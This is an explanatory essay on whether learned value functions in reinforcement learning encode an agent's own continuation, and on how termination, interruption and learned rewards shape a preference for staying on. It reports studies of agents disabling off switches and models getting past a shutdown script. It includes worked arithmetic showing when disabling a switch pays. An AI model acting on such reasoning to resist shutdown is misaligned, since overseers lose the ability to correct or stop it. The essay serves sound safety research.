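# Do learned value functions represent the agent's own continued operation?

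## What value functions are, and three things the question can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models. Many of these systems contain a value function, which estimates how much reward still lies ahead. That amount depends partly on whether the program keeps running, since a program that is switched off collects no more reward. Whether trained networks represent this connection is an empirical question, but it can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

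### The basic terms

The agent is the learner, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

Take a delivery robot in an office building. Its state includes its position, the parcels still on board and its battery charge. It can move, hand over a parcel or plug itself in. Its designers give it a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and 0 for everything else.

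The return is the sum of future rewards from a given moment, with later rewards usually discounted. In the notation of Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the return from step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps away counts for 0.86 now, and one seventeen steps away for 0.84. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

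The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent goes on acting by its current policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The E stands for an average over chance events in the environment and over the policy's random choices. Because V depends on the policy, the same state has a lower value for a clumsy robot than for a skilled one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot is carrying three parcels, which it will deliver one per step. The value of its state is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the battery holds charge for only two deliveries and the robot never recharges, it never delivers the third parcel and the value is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

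Values of neighbouring states fit together. The one-step Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this as

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. The value of a state equals the reward expected now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. For the robot with a full battery, one delivery brings a reward of 1 and leaves two parcels, worth 1.9, and 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 is again 2.71. The equation is useful for training because a network can learn from every single step: the reward just received, plus the discounted estimate for the next state, serves as the target for the current estimate. When the next state is terminal, meaning that the episode is over and no more reward arrives, its value is zero.

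### Four places to look for a value estimate

The value function is a mathematical quantity. A program can only contain an approximation of it, usually a neural network. Researchers often call that network "the value function" too, and *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) mentions this usage and follows it. Using the term for both does little harm in most work on reinforcement learning, but it can mislead here because the question could be about any of four different objects.

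| Object | What training fits it to | When it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | The return from a state under the current policy | During training, to adjust the policy |
| Value head | The same quantity, through a small output layer on a shared network | Mostly during training |
| Reward model | The preferences of human or AI judges between responses or outcomes | During training, as the source of reward; sometimes later, to choose among finished answers |
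| Value information inside a policy network | Nothing directly: training fits the network's actions, and any estimate of reward ahead arises along the way | Potentially whenever the agent acts |

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the language model as the policy, the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The reward usually arrives only once the answer is complete, so a critic estimates from a partial answer how well the whole will score. Engineers often train a second neural network as the critic, according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). A training episode typically ends when the answer ends, which is different from someone shutting the model down.

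A reward model scores a response or outcome, whereas a critic forecasts what will follow from an unfinished situation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the common way of fitting a reward model. Judges see two stretches of behaviour and choose the better one. The fitting procedure assumes that the probability of choosing the first is σ(R₁ − R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two stretches and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the totals differ by 1, the predicted chance that judges choose the higher-scoring stretch is about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the predicted choices best match the recorded ones. When the reward model supplies the r in the equations above, a critic learns to forecast the reward model's scores, so a quirk in the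 reward model carries over into the critic.

### The critic's work ends with training

In actor-critic methods one network, the actor, chooses actions while the critic estimates the value function. The simplest version compares two numbers after each step: the critic's estimate for the state the agent has left, and the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached. The difference is

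δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If δ is positive, things went better than the critic's estimate implied, and the training algorithm makes the action just taken more probable in that state. If δ is negative, the algorithm makes that action less probable. The algorithm also uses δ to correct the critic's estimate.

Suppose the robot again has three parcels and enough charge for two deliveries, a state worth 1.9. By chance it plugs itself in for one step, which earns no reward but leaves it with enough charge for all three deliveries, a state worth 2.71. Here δ is 0 + 0.9 × 2.71 − 1.9, or about 0.54. Because δ is positive, the algorithm strengthens the action of plugging in. After many such steps, the actor consistently tends to recharge when the battery runs low. The engineers can then delete the critic without affecting that tendency, because the finished robot chooses its actions by feeding its state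 to the actor alone.

A finding about a critic is therefore mainly a finding about the pressures that shaped the policy during training. It may explain why the robot recharges, but it does not show that anything in the deployed robot computes the value of staying on. Showing that would require looking inside the actor. The case is slightly different for a value head, which shares layers with the policy. Its output may go unused after training, but the policy still uses the shared layers.

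Methods differ in how much they rely on a critic. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) contrasts PPO, a widely used algorithm in which the critic's estimates reduce random variation in the policy's updates, with SAC, in which the critic guides those updates directly. Other methods common for language models, such as REINFORCE and GRPO, need no learned value function. A language model trained this way has no critic to examine, though its activations may still carry information about expected reward. Some agents do not divide the work between a critic and a policy in this way, because they choose actions by comparing value estimates as they run. In these agents, the estimates directly affect behaviour.

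### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that the network contains a readable continuation feature, meaning one that varies with whether, or how long, the agent itself will keep running. To check this for the robot, a researcher would record the critic's activations in thousands of states and train a probe, a small model that predicts a quantity from another network's activations, to recover the battery level. If the probe succeeds on states outside its training set, the claim holds. The claim is easy to satisfy because the battery gauge is one of the critic's inputs, so traces of it may well persist in the network whether or not anything downstream uses them. A second probe might recover the colour of the corridor just as well. Battery level counts as a continuation feature only because a flat battery stops the robot. If the robot ran on mains power, the same probe result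 would not be evidence of a continuation feature.

A stronger claim is that the value output depends on the feature. We can test this with a counterfactual edit, lowering the battery reading while holding the position and parcels fixed, and recording how the estimate changes. If it falls from 2.71 to 1.9, the critic responds to the battery, and does so correctly, since the robot will deliver one fewer parcel. The critic assigns value to running here as a means of making deliveries.

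Naderi and colleagues made edits of this kind to the critic of an agent trained in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an episode ends when the agent's health runs out. They varied the agent's health, its stored water and the presence of water nearby. Nearby water usually raised the critic's value estimate most when health and stored water were both low, so the estimate depends on a quantity closely tied to continuing. But Crafter also gives a reward of 0.1 for each point of health gained and deducts 0.1 for each point lost, so the edits alone do not separate the effect of the episode possibly ending from the effect of these smaller rewards.

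The strongest claim is that running is valued as an end, that it still adds value when no other reward is at stake. Let the robot deliver its last parcel, and let it be certain that no more will come. Every future reward is now zero, and the correct estimate is zero with a full battery or a flat one. If the network nevertheless returns 0.4 for the full battery and 0 for the flat one, the deliveries cannot account for the gap. In symbols, the second claim needs only

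V(full battery, three parcels) > V(low battery, three parcels)

whereas the third needs

V(full battery, no parcels ever again) > V(flat battery, no parcels ever again).

An accurate critic can satisfy the last line only if running is itself rewarded. Designers might have added a small bonus for each step of operation, or a reward model might have learned to score a charged battery highly. If running isn't rewarded, a critic that satisfies that line is wrong. During training, a full battery may nearly always have coincided with parcels to deliver, so the network may never have learned that charge is worthless without them. Whether to call such an error an end is partly a matter of terminology, but its source affects how far it would persist with more training, and telling the possibilities apart takes purpose-built tests.

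Reward models can also reward a means as if it were an end. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and care about her health. A reward model fitted to her choices can end up rewarding vegetables as such, because the usual fitting procedure treats her anticipation of later reward as immediate reward. In their shutdown example, a person wants the agent to shut down, but the reward model learns to reward steps *towards* shutting down, so the agent stays on to keep collecting that reward. They present this as an agent treating self-preservation as an end in itself. It does not qualify on the stricter definition, because staying on would be worth nothing without the misplaced rewards.

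The Crafter agent is some evidence against the third claim, though only for one agent. In 69% of 10,000 evaluation episodes, it walked into lava, which ended the episode without reducing its reward. Naderi and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was below zero in about 72% of the states just before it did so. With few achievements left to collect and health losses ahead, stopping had become more rewarding than continuing. Those estimates would be hard to reconcile with a large fixed bonus for continuing to run. However, Crafter gives no reward for survival itself, so an agent with a different reward could differ on this point.

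The strongest of the three claims implies the other two. If the output assigns value to running as an end, it must depend on information about running, and the network must contain that information, even if a simple probe fails to find it. The reverse does not hold, because the battery level may be readable from the network without affecting the value estimate, and the estimate may fall with the battery only because losing power would mean fewer parcels.

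### Why anyone asks

Interest in this question comes from an argument about shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reconstructs the informal version, known as the argument from instrumental convergence. The argument is that, for a wide range of goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it preserves itself, so agents with such goals are likely to pursue self-preservation, which includes avoiding shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more exact result about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. He makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably act to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the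 button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press.

Suppose the robot estimates the value of running at 2.71 and of being off at 0. There is a one-half chance that someone will press the off button, and the robot can reduce that chance to one fifth without losing any reward. Leaving the button alone is then worth about 1.36, and interfering is worth about 2.17. If the robot values running only as a means, its reason to interfere disappears after the last parcel, when both options are worth nothing, but if it values running as an end, the reason remains. This is the main practical difference between the second claim and the third.

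Thorstad objects that such arguments need further assumptions before they support fears of catastrophe. An agent may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes. A request to shut down should also raise the agent's estimate of the chance that continuing to run will end badly. So if a value function favors running when measured in situations where nobody has asked the agent to stop, it may not favor running once someone has.

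The claim about predicting shutdown avoidance does not follow from any of the other three. The critic may have been removed by the time the agent is deployed, or the agent may have no action that affects the switch. Avoidance can also have other causes. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got past the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt urging compliance with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A model that was only trying to finish its assigned problems could have behaved this way without any internal estimate of the value of continuing to run. Evidence for the predictive claim would have to show that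 a measurement inside the network helps predict which runs end in avoidance, beyond what can be predicted from the wording of the prompt.

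## How the end of an episode enters the value estimate

A critic learns about stopping from its training target, which includes the discounted estimate for the next state unless that state is terminal. Researchers call this use of one estimate to train another bootstrapping. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both cases with one formula, which in simplified notation is

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

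where d is 1 if the next state s′ is terminal and 0 otherwise. Because of this term, an accurate value estimate depends on how likely the episode is to end. Whether a higher chance of ending raises or lowers the estimate depends on the rewards.

### From the last step backwards

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step, γ is 0.99, and the episode has three steps left. On the last step, the termination flag d is 1, so the target is 1. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 for the step before, and 1 + 0.99 × 1.99 ≈ 2.97 for the step before that. If the episode never ended, the same procedure would converge to 100.

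The critic learns about endings only through its targets, which are low in states shortly before an episode ends. It can match those targets only by using inputs that distinguish these states from others, such as the delivery robot's battery gauge. If episodes ended at random and no input predicted when, the best available estimate would be an average over long and short episodes, and a continuation feature would not improve it. So an accurate critic has to track the chance of ending only as far as its inputs reveal it, and only where reward depends on it.

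*ReBound* (2026), a paper on training driving agents, covers the common case in which a collision ends the episode. Its network estimates the value of taking a particular action, and the target trains it to predict the reward collected up to the first collision. If driving earns reward, this can discourage crashing even without a penalty, because the agent collects no more reward after a crash.

### What a chance of stopping costs

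The size of the effect is easiest to see when the reward is constant. Let the agent receive r at every step, and let the episode then end with stopping probability h. If it continues, the agent is in the same position as before, with the same value V. If it ends, the value is zero. Therefore

V = r + γ[(1 − h)V + h × 0]

Moving the terms in V to one side gives V[1 − γ(1 − h)] = r, and so

V = r / (1 − γ(1 − h))

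| Stopping probability h | r = +1, γ = 0.99 | r = −1, γ = 0.99 | r = +1, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −100 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | −91.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | −50.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | −9.2 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

With a reward of 1 per step and γ at 0.99, a 1% chance of stopping at each step cuts the value by about half. An agent would gain from permanently removing this risk even if it had to give up 49 units of reward to do so. With γ at 0.9, the same risk lowers the value by only about 8%, because the agent already gives little weight to distant rewards. How much a small risk of shutdown should lower a critic's estimate therefore depends heavily on the designers' choice of discount factor.

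With a reward of −1, a higher chance of stopping raises the value, because an ended episode is worth 0, which is better than −100 or −50. The Crafter agent's walks into lava fit this half of the table. Most tasks mix positive and negative rewards, so the effect of ending depends on whether the return the agent can expect from continuing is above or below zero.

### The discount factor as a chance of survival

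In the formula for V, γ and 1 − h appear only as a product. An agent with γ = 0.99 and no risk of stopping has a value of 100, and so does an agent with no discounting and a 1% risk of stopping at each step. We can therefore read a discount factor of 0.99 as a 99% chance of surviving each step, which gives an expected run of 100 steps.

Some training methods exploit the equivalence between discounting future rewards and a chance of dying. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic's target multiplies γ by a continuation factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks exponentially as the agent violates safety constraints more severely. If a violation lowers the factor to 0.5, all later rewards count half as much, just as they would if the agent had a 50% chance of dying at that point. But a violation doesn't end the episode, which continues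 until the environment ends it.

This makes a critic's estimates harder to interpret. A feature that predicts the continuation factor would lower the output just as a feature that predicts real endings would. But it would not be a continuation feature in the sense used here, because the agent keeps running whatever the factor's value.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, so the differences between states and the best policy do not change. When episodes can end, the constant adds c/(1 − γ(1 − h)) in the simple case above, which is larger in magnitude where stopping is less likely. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes, and a negative one favours short episodes. The change from +1 to −1 in the table is such a shift, with c = −2.

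AIXI is a mathematical idealisation of a learning agent, far too demanding for any computer to run. The probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They proved that, for AIXI and related agents, it has exactly the same effect on values as an equal probability of moving into a permanent state with zero reward.

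Because death has a value of zero, the range of possible rewards affects whether an agent avoids it. Suppose an agent knows its environment and has an action that would certainly kill it at once. It will take that action if all rewards are negative, but not if all rewards are zero or above and some other action leads to a value other than zero. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst outcome into the best, because the value of death stays at zero while the other values fall. If the designers gave death an explicit reward and shifted that as well, the agent's preference would not change.

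An example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) can show that the flip does not require negative rewards. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment terminates before the agent receives it. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always playing safe has a value of 1 and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3. Subtracting 0.75 from both rewards leaves them positive, at 0.25 and 1.25. Playing safe then has a value of 0.25 and taking the risk has a value of about 0.42, so the agent does better by accepting an even chance of termination at every step.

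Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability in AIXI's predictions is really a chance of death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and think it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. Their objection is about AIXI's beliefs, so the arithmetic still holds for environments that really can terminate, including theirs.

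Martin and colleagues point out that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. Death is equivalent to a state with zero reward, and that zero follows from rewards no longer arriving, so it need not appear anywhere in the agent's model. A trained critic could likewise estimate values accurately without a separate feature for its own ending, and researchers may therefore not find one inside the network. The relevant information might be spread across features that track battery charge, nearby hazards and anything else that predicts the end.

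### Rewards for survival alone

In some tasks, the only reward is for staying in operation. In one standard exercise, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and receives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls. The value is then the expected discounted number of steps remaining, and the r = +1 columns of the table apply directly. Continued operation is valued as an end here, but finding this in the critic would show only that the critic had learned its task.

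The designers could instead give no reward until the pole falls and then a penalty of −1. If the penalty arrives on the step when the episode ends, the value is

V = −h / (1 − γ(1 − h))

With γ at 0.99, this is 0 when h is 0, about −0.50 when h is 0.01, and about −0.92 when h is 0.1. A lower risk is still better, but this scheme relies on discounting to reward delay. With γ at 1, the value is −1 for every h above zero, because the pole is certain to fall eventually and the penalty is the same whenever it falls. An agent trained that way would gain nothing by postponing a fall it could not avoid.

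*On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) derives a reward from the probability of survival. The probability of surviving many steps is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards. The reward for each step is therefore the logarithm of the probability of surviving it, which is 0 for a safe step and −0.69 for an even chance of survival. Maximising the expected sum of these rewards raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the overall survival probability.

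Yoshida trained an agent on a three-by-three grid. The agent's battery lost one point per step, eating food restored five, and eating poison halved the chance of survival. Survival was most likely at a charge of 60 and became less likely on either side. At a full charge of 100, the chance of surviving a step was only about 0.2. The trained agent kept its charge near 60, usually ate no poison, and lived much longer than a random agent, which typically lasted no more than 25 steps. More charge did not always mean a longer life, so a probe for battery level would miss part of the information the critic needed.

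All of Yoshida's rewards are zero or negative, which by the earlier reasoning should make death attractive. The derivation avoids this by adding up rewards over a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent would have survived them. In the experiment, episodes stopped at death, but an agent that kept its charge near 60 and avoided the poison lost almost nothing per step, so it had little to gain by dying.

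### When the episode stops but the task does not

Programmers often end episodes early, for example after 1,000 steps, so that the agent can practise from a new starting point. This is called truncation, while termination means that the task itself is over. After a truncation the agent could have gone on earning reward, so the target should keep the estimate for the next state. *rl-triton* (2026) describes fast software for these calculations, which uses zero as the next state's value after a termination and a separately supplied estimate after a truncation. The estimate has to be supplied separately because the next entry in memory belongs to the next episode.

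Mistakes are possible in both directions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes bootstrapping across a real ending as the most common error in computing returns, and warns that the critic then learns "fake continuation values". If the state stored after each ending is the first state of a new episode, an agent that earns 1 per step appears never to stop, and the critic's estimate settles at 100 whatever the value of h. A one-line programming error would thus make the estimate insensitive to signs of the agent's ending. The textbook's check is that the target must equal the immediate reward at every terminal step.

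The opposite error is to treat a time limit as a real ending. With a reward of 1 per step and γ at 0.99, a state fifty steps before the limit then gets a value of 39.5 instead of 100. If the critic's input doesn't include the time left, states that look identical have different targets at different times, and the critic learns an average of them. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) calls this a common mistake and proposes partial-episode bootstrapping, which keeps the next state's estimated value in the target at a time limit and drops it only when the environment itself ends the episode.

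Their experiments, now eight years old, showed how much this could matter. One used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. An agent trained with the repair on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. Another experiment used three-step episodes in a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. The standard agent always headed for the nearer goal, while the repaired agent learned to head for the better one, even when it was too far to reach within a training episode.

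When a deadline was part of the task, Pardo and colleagues gave the agent the remaining time as an input. On a pendulum-balancing task, the critic's estimate then declined as the deadline approached, while a critic without this input learned a constant estimate. In Hopper, the agent with this input threw itself forward just before time ran out, because a fall after the deadline did not reduce its return. Here the remaining time is a continuation feature. Under partial-episode bootstrapping, the remaining time would not help predict value, so an accurate critic would ignore it.

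Time limits still bias value estimates in recent robotics work. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes data that record timed-out robot trials as failures, as if the robot would never have reached its goal. Value functions fitted to such data underestimate the policy's value. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reduces the error by letting episodes run past their nominal limit until discounting makes the missing rewards negligible. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, the rewards still missing after n extra steps would add at most 100 × 0.99ⁿ to the discounted return, which falls below 1 after 459 steps.

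The same choice between termination and truncation arises when a person halts a robot with an emergency stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies this kind of intervention.

### Learned rewards that prolong or shorten episodes

Endings cause a further problem when the reward is itself learned. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert without a hand-written reward. A discriminator network learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward when its actions look more like the expert's. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both increase with D, but if the value after a terminal state is still zero, the first rewards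 the agent for staying in the episode and the second rewards it for leaving.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the first case with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A fully trained discriminator gives these two moves rewards of about 0.3 and 0.48, and a move from state 2 back to state 1 a reward near zero. With γ at 0.99, copying the expert gives a return of about 0.77. Going back once before finishing gives about 1.06, because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. An agent that maximises this reward will put off reaching the goal.

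Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these effects survival bias and termination bias. They worked out when an agent earns more by looping forever than by finishing. In their example, an expert-like action earns R and any other action earns 0. Finishing earns R once, while looping earns 0 and R alternately, starting with 0, for a discounted total of γR/(1 − γ²). This total exceeds R whenever γ is above about 0.618, and is roughly fifty times R when γ is 0.99.

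A survival bias can also make an imitation method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action in Hopper, so the agent earned the same positive reward at each step and learned nothing about the expert. This was in effect a pure survival reward, yet the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score because staying upright is much of what Hopper requires.

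Their repair was to learn the value of ending instead of fixing it at zero. If V_end is the value of having ended, the formula for constant reward becomes

V = (r + γhV_end) / (1 − γ(1 − h))

When V_end equals r/(1 − γ), the value of running forever, the probability of stopping does not affect the value estimate. A higher probability of stopping lowers the estimate if V_end is below this level and raises it if V_end is above. Discriminator-Actor-Critic represents the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. The discriminator scores this state like any other, so the agent earns a high reward for ending when the expert's demonstrations also end. On simulated robot-arm tasks where the aim was to finish quickly, agents with an always-positive reward and no absorbing state failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, while agents with the absorbing state learned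 quickly.

The repair has a weakness when an episode can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of it on small grid tasks. In Empty, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. In DistShift, reaching either the goal or lava ends it. The success rates were as follows.

| Reward | Empty | GoToDoor | DistShift |
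|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive, −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative, log D | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| Constant negative, log 0.5 | 100% | 38% | 65% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 26% | 76% |
| Either sign, log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 97% | 97% |

An agent trained with a constant negative reward solved the Empty environment every time, even though that reward contains no information about the expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop receiving it. Discriminator-Actor-Critic did badly in GoToDoor. Jena and colleagues attribute this to its use of a single absorbing state for all endings, which can make opening the wrong door look like success.

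Jena and colleagues recommend the reward in the last row, which can take either sign. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that, early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so this reward is mostly negative and agents often learn to end the episode early. In arguing for the reward, Jena and colleagues assume a perfect discriminator that gives positive reward for every expert action, but an agent that has just started training earns few positive rewards.

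*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) supports the concern about bias with a much larger comparison, covering more than 500,000 trained agents and ten tasks. In five of the tasks, episodes varied in length, and longer episodes were associated with better behaviour. The always-positive reward did much better than the others on these five tasks, but adding an absorbing state removed its advantage, which suggests that much of its success had come from rewarding survival.

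*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to two diagnostic tasks. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or leave from the second state to a third that ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every step earns +1, so the best policy is to stay to the end. In EarlyTerm−, every step earns −1, so the best policy is to leave as soon as possible. An algorithm with a built-in bias toward staying or leaving will do well on one task and badly on the other.

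Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of the same imitation algorithm, GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. They also tested a method that learns rewards from preferences between clips of behaviour. It compared clips of equal length and ignored which ones would end the episode early, so it gave every clip the same reward. Its performance ranged from expert level to random level, depending on the reward function's random starting values.

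Training should therefore make an accurate critic's estimate somewhat sensitive to ending whenever reward is at stake and its inputs predict the ending. Whether the estimate rises or falls as an ending becomes more likely depends on the rewards and on the value that the designers or the learning algorithm assigned to the terminal state. A critic whose estimate falls when shutdown becomes more likely may only have learned that running earns reward.

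## How interruptions, thin data and new situations change the preference for continuing

So far we have assumed that the chance of stopping is part of the task and that the learner has seen enough endings to estimate how much reward it loses when a run ends. Often neither is true, because people halt agents during training, recorded data may break off just where a run went wrong, and a deployed agent may face a shutdown choice unlike any it has seen. Any of these can lead an agent to rank running above stopping even though nobody rewarded it for running, but some training methods prevent this.

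### Interruptions during training

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it back in, so it earns nothing. The designers want the robot to fetch boxes from outside. But if the learning process treats the person's interventions as part of the outdoor environment, the robot has a reason to stay inside, and would have a similar reason to disable its off switch.

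Suppose an agent is heading down a corridor toward a goal, and a switch on the direct route halts it permanently with probability 0.5. A detour of two extra steps disables the switch. If an uninterrupted run along the direct route is worth 1, the direct route with the switch active is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The detour delays the same reward by two steps, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9 it is worth 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that learns these values will therefore disable the switch.

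If q is the probability that the agent is stopped at some point in the task, a k-step detour to disable the switch increases the expected return whenever γᵏ > 1 − q. For a two-step detour, q must exceed 0.19 when γ is 0.9, but only 0.02 when γ is 0.99. An agent that discounts little can therefore gain from disabling a switch that people rarely use.

Leaving the interruptions out of the update reverses the ranking, because the direct route is then worth 1 and the detour is still worth 0.81. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns in the long run to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, however often people interrupt it. Such an agent neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, so the environment stays the same. The button must also fail sometimes early in training, or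 the agent might never explore what lies beyond the point where people stop it.

Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its target. Many algorithms estimate an action value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. Two classic ones use these targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning's target uses the maximum value over all possible next actions, while Sarsa's uses the value of a′, the action the agent took next. Suppose an interruption in the corridor forces the action "stay" in place of "go forward". Under Sarsa, the forced action enters the target in half the runs, so the estimate for walking into the corridor settles near 0.5. Under Q-learning, that estimate stays at 1 because the best next action is still "go forward". A halted run changes only the estimate for "stay", and barely lowers it, because the best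 next action from the same cell is again "go forward" and Q-learning treats the halt as a one-step delay.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough exploration, and that Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, one routine gives a reward of 1 per step but exposes the agent to interruptions, and a second gives 0.9 with no interruptions. With γ at 0.5, the routines are worth 2 and 1.8 if no interruptions occur. If interruptions occur at least half the time, the first routine is worth at most 1.75, so a learner that counts them chooses the second. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. Its update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forces a different one. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly could be fixed as easily.

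The protection fails if a shutdown is recorded as a terminal state. It works because the record shows a forced action, after which the agent could in principle have gone on. With a terminal state, the target instead contains that state's value of zero, and Q-learning also arrives at 0.5 for the direct route. The proof for Q-learning and Sarsa assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it covers an agent that people hold still or steer away and later release, but not one that is shut down permanently.

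Simpler remedies also have problems. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted runs from the data is likely to introduce a bias. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) considers switching off learning whenever someone presses the button. But the interrupted trial still yields less reward than one in which the agent happened to block the button, so the agent can learn to block it. Hiding the button fails for the same reason, since the agent only has to discover that locking a door leads to longer trials. Compensating the agent with extra reward for each interruption requires giving the right amount in the right states, and too much would encourage the agent to press the button itself.

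One proposal moves the agent into a simulation when someone presses the button. The agent keeps collecting simulated reward while a person steers the real machine, so it never experiences a loss. The same paper tested interruptions on a small grid, where the agent earned 10 points for each step in one cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. An agent trained without interruptions earned 9,967 points per trial. When interruptions began after training, its total fell to 5,655, but it did not disable the button because it had never had the chance to learn that the button reduced its reward.

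### Which agents disabled the switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a version of the corridor for neural networks. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. One cell on the short route has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends, which can take up to 100 steps. Stepping on a button elsewhere removes the risk but makes the walk longer. Being held is worse here than having the episode end, because the agent keeps losing points.

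Two agents trained for a million steps each. A2C, an actor-critic method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But Rainbow's result depended on the software crediting each outcome to the action carried out, even when the environment had overridden Rainbow's choice. If the software had credited the action Rainbow proposed, the interruptions would have lowered its value estimate for moving forward.

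Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether a method is on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy it is following, or off-policy, meaning it can learn about another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction does not account for the difference. They compared four algorithms on the off-switch task and on a simplified version of another task from the same collection, in which a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes many later actions random.

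| Algorithm | Next action in the update | Disables the switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None; selects policies by total reward | Yes | No |

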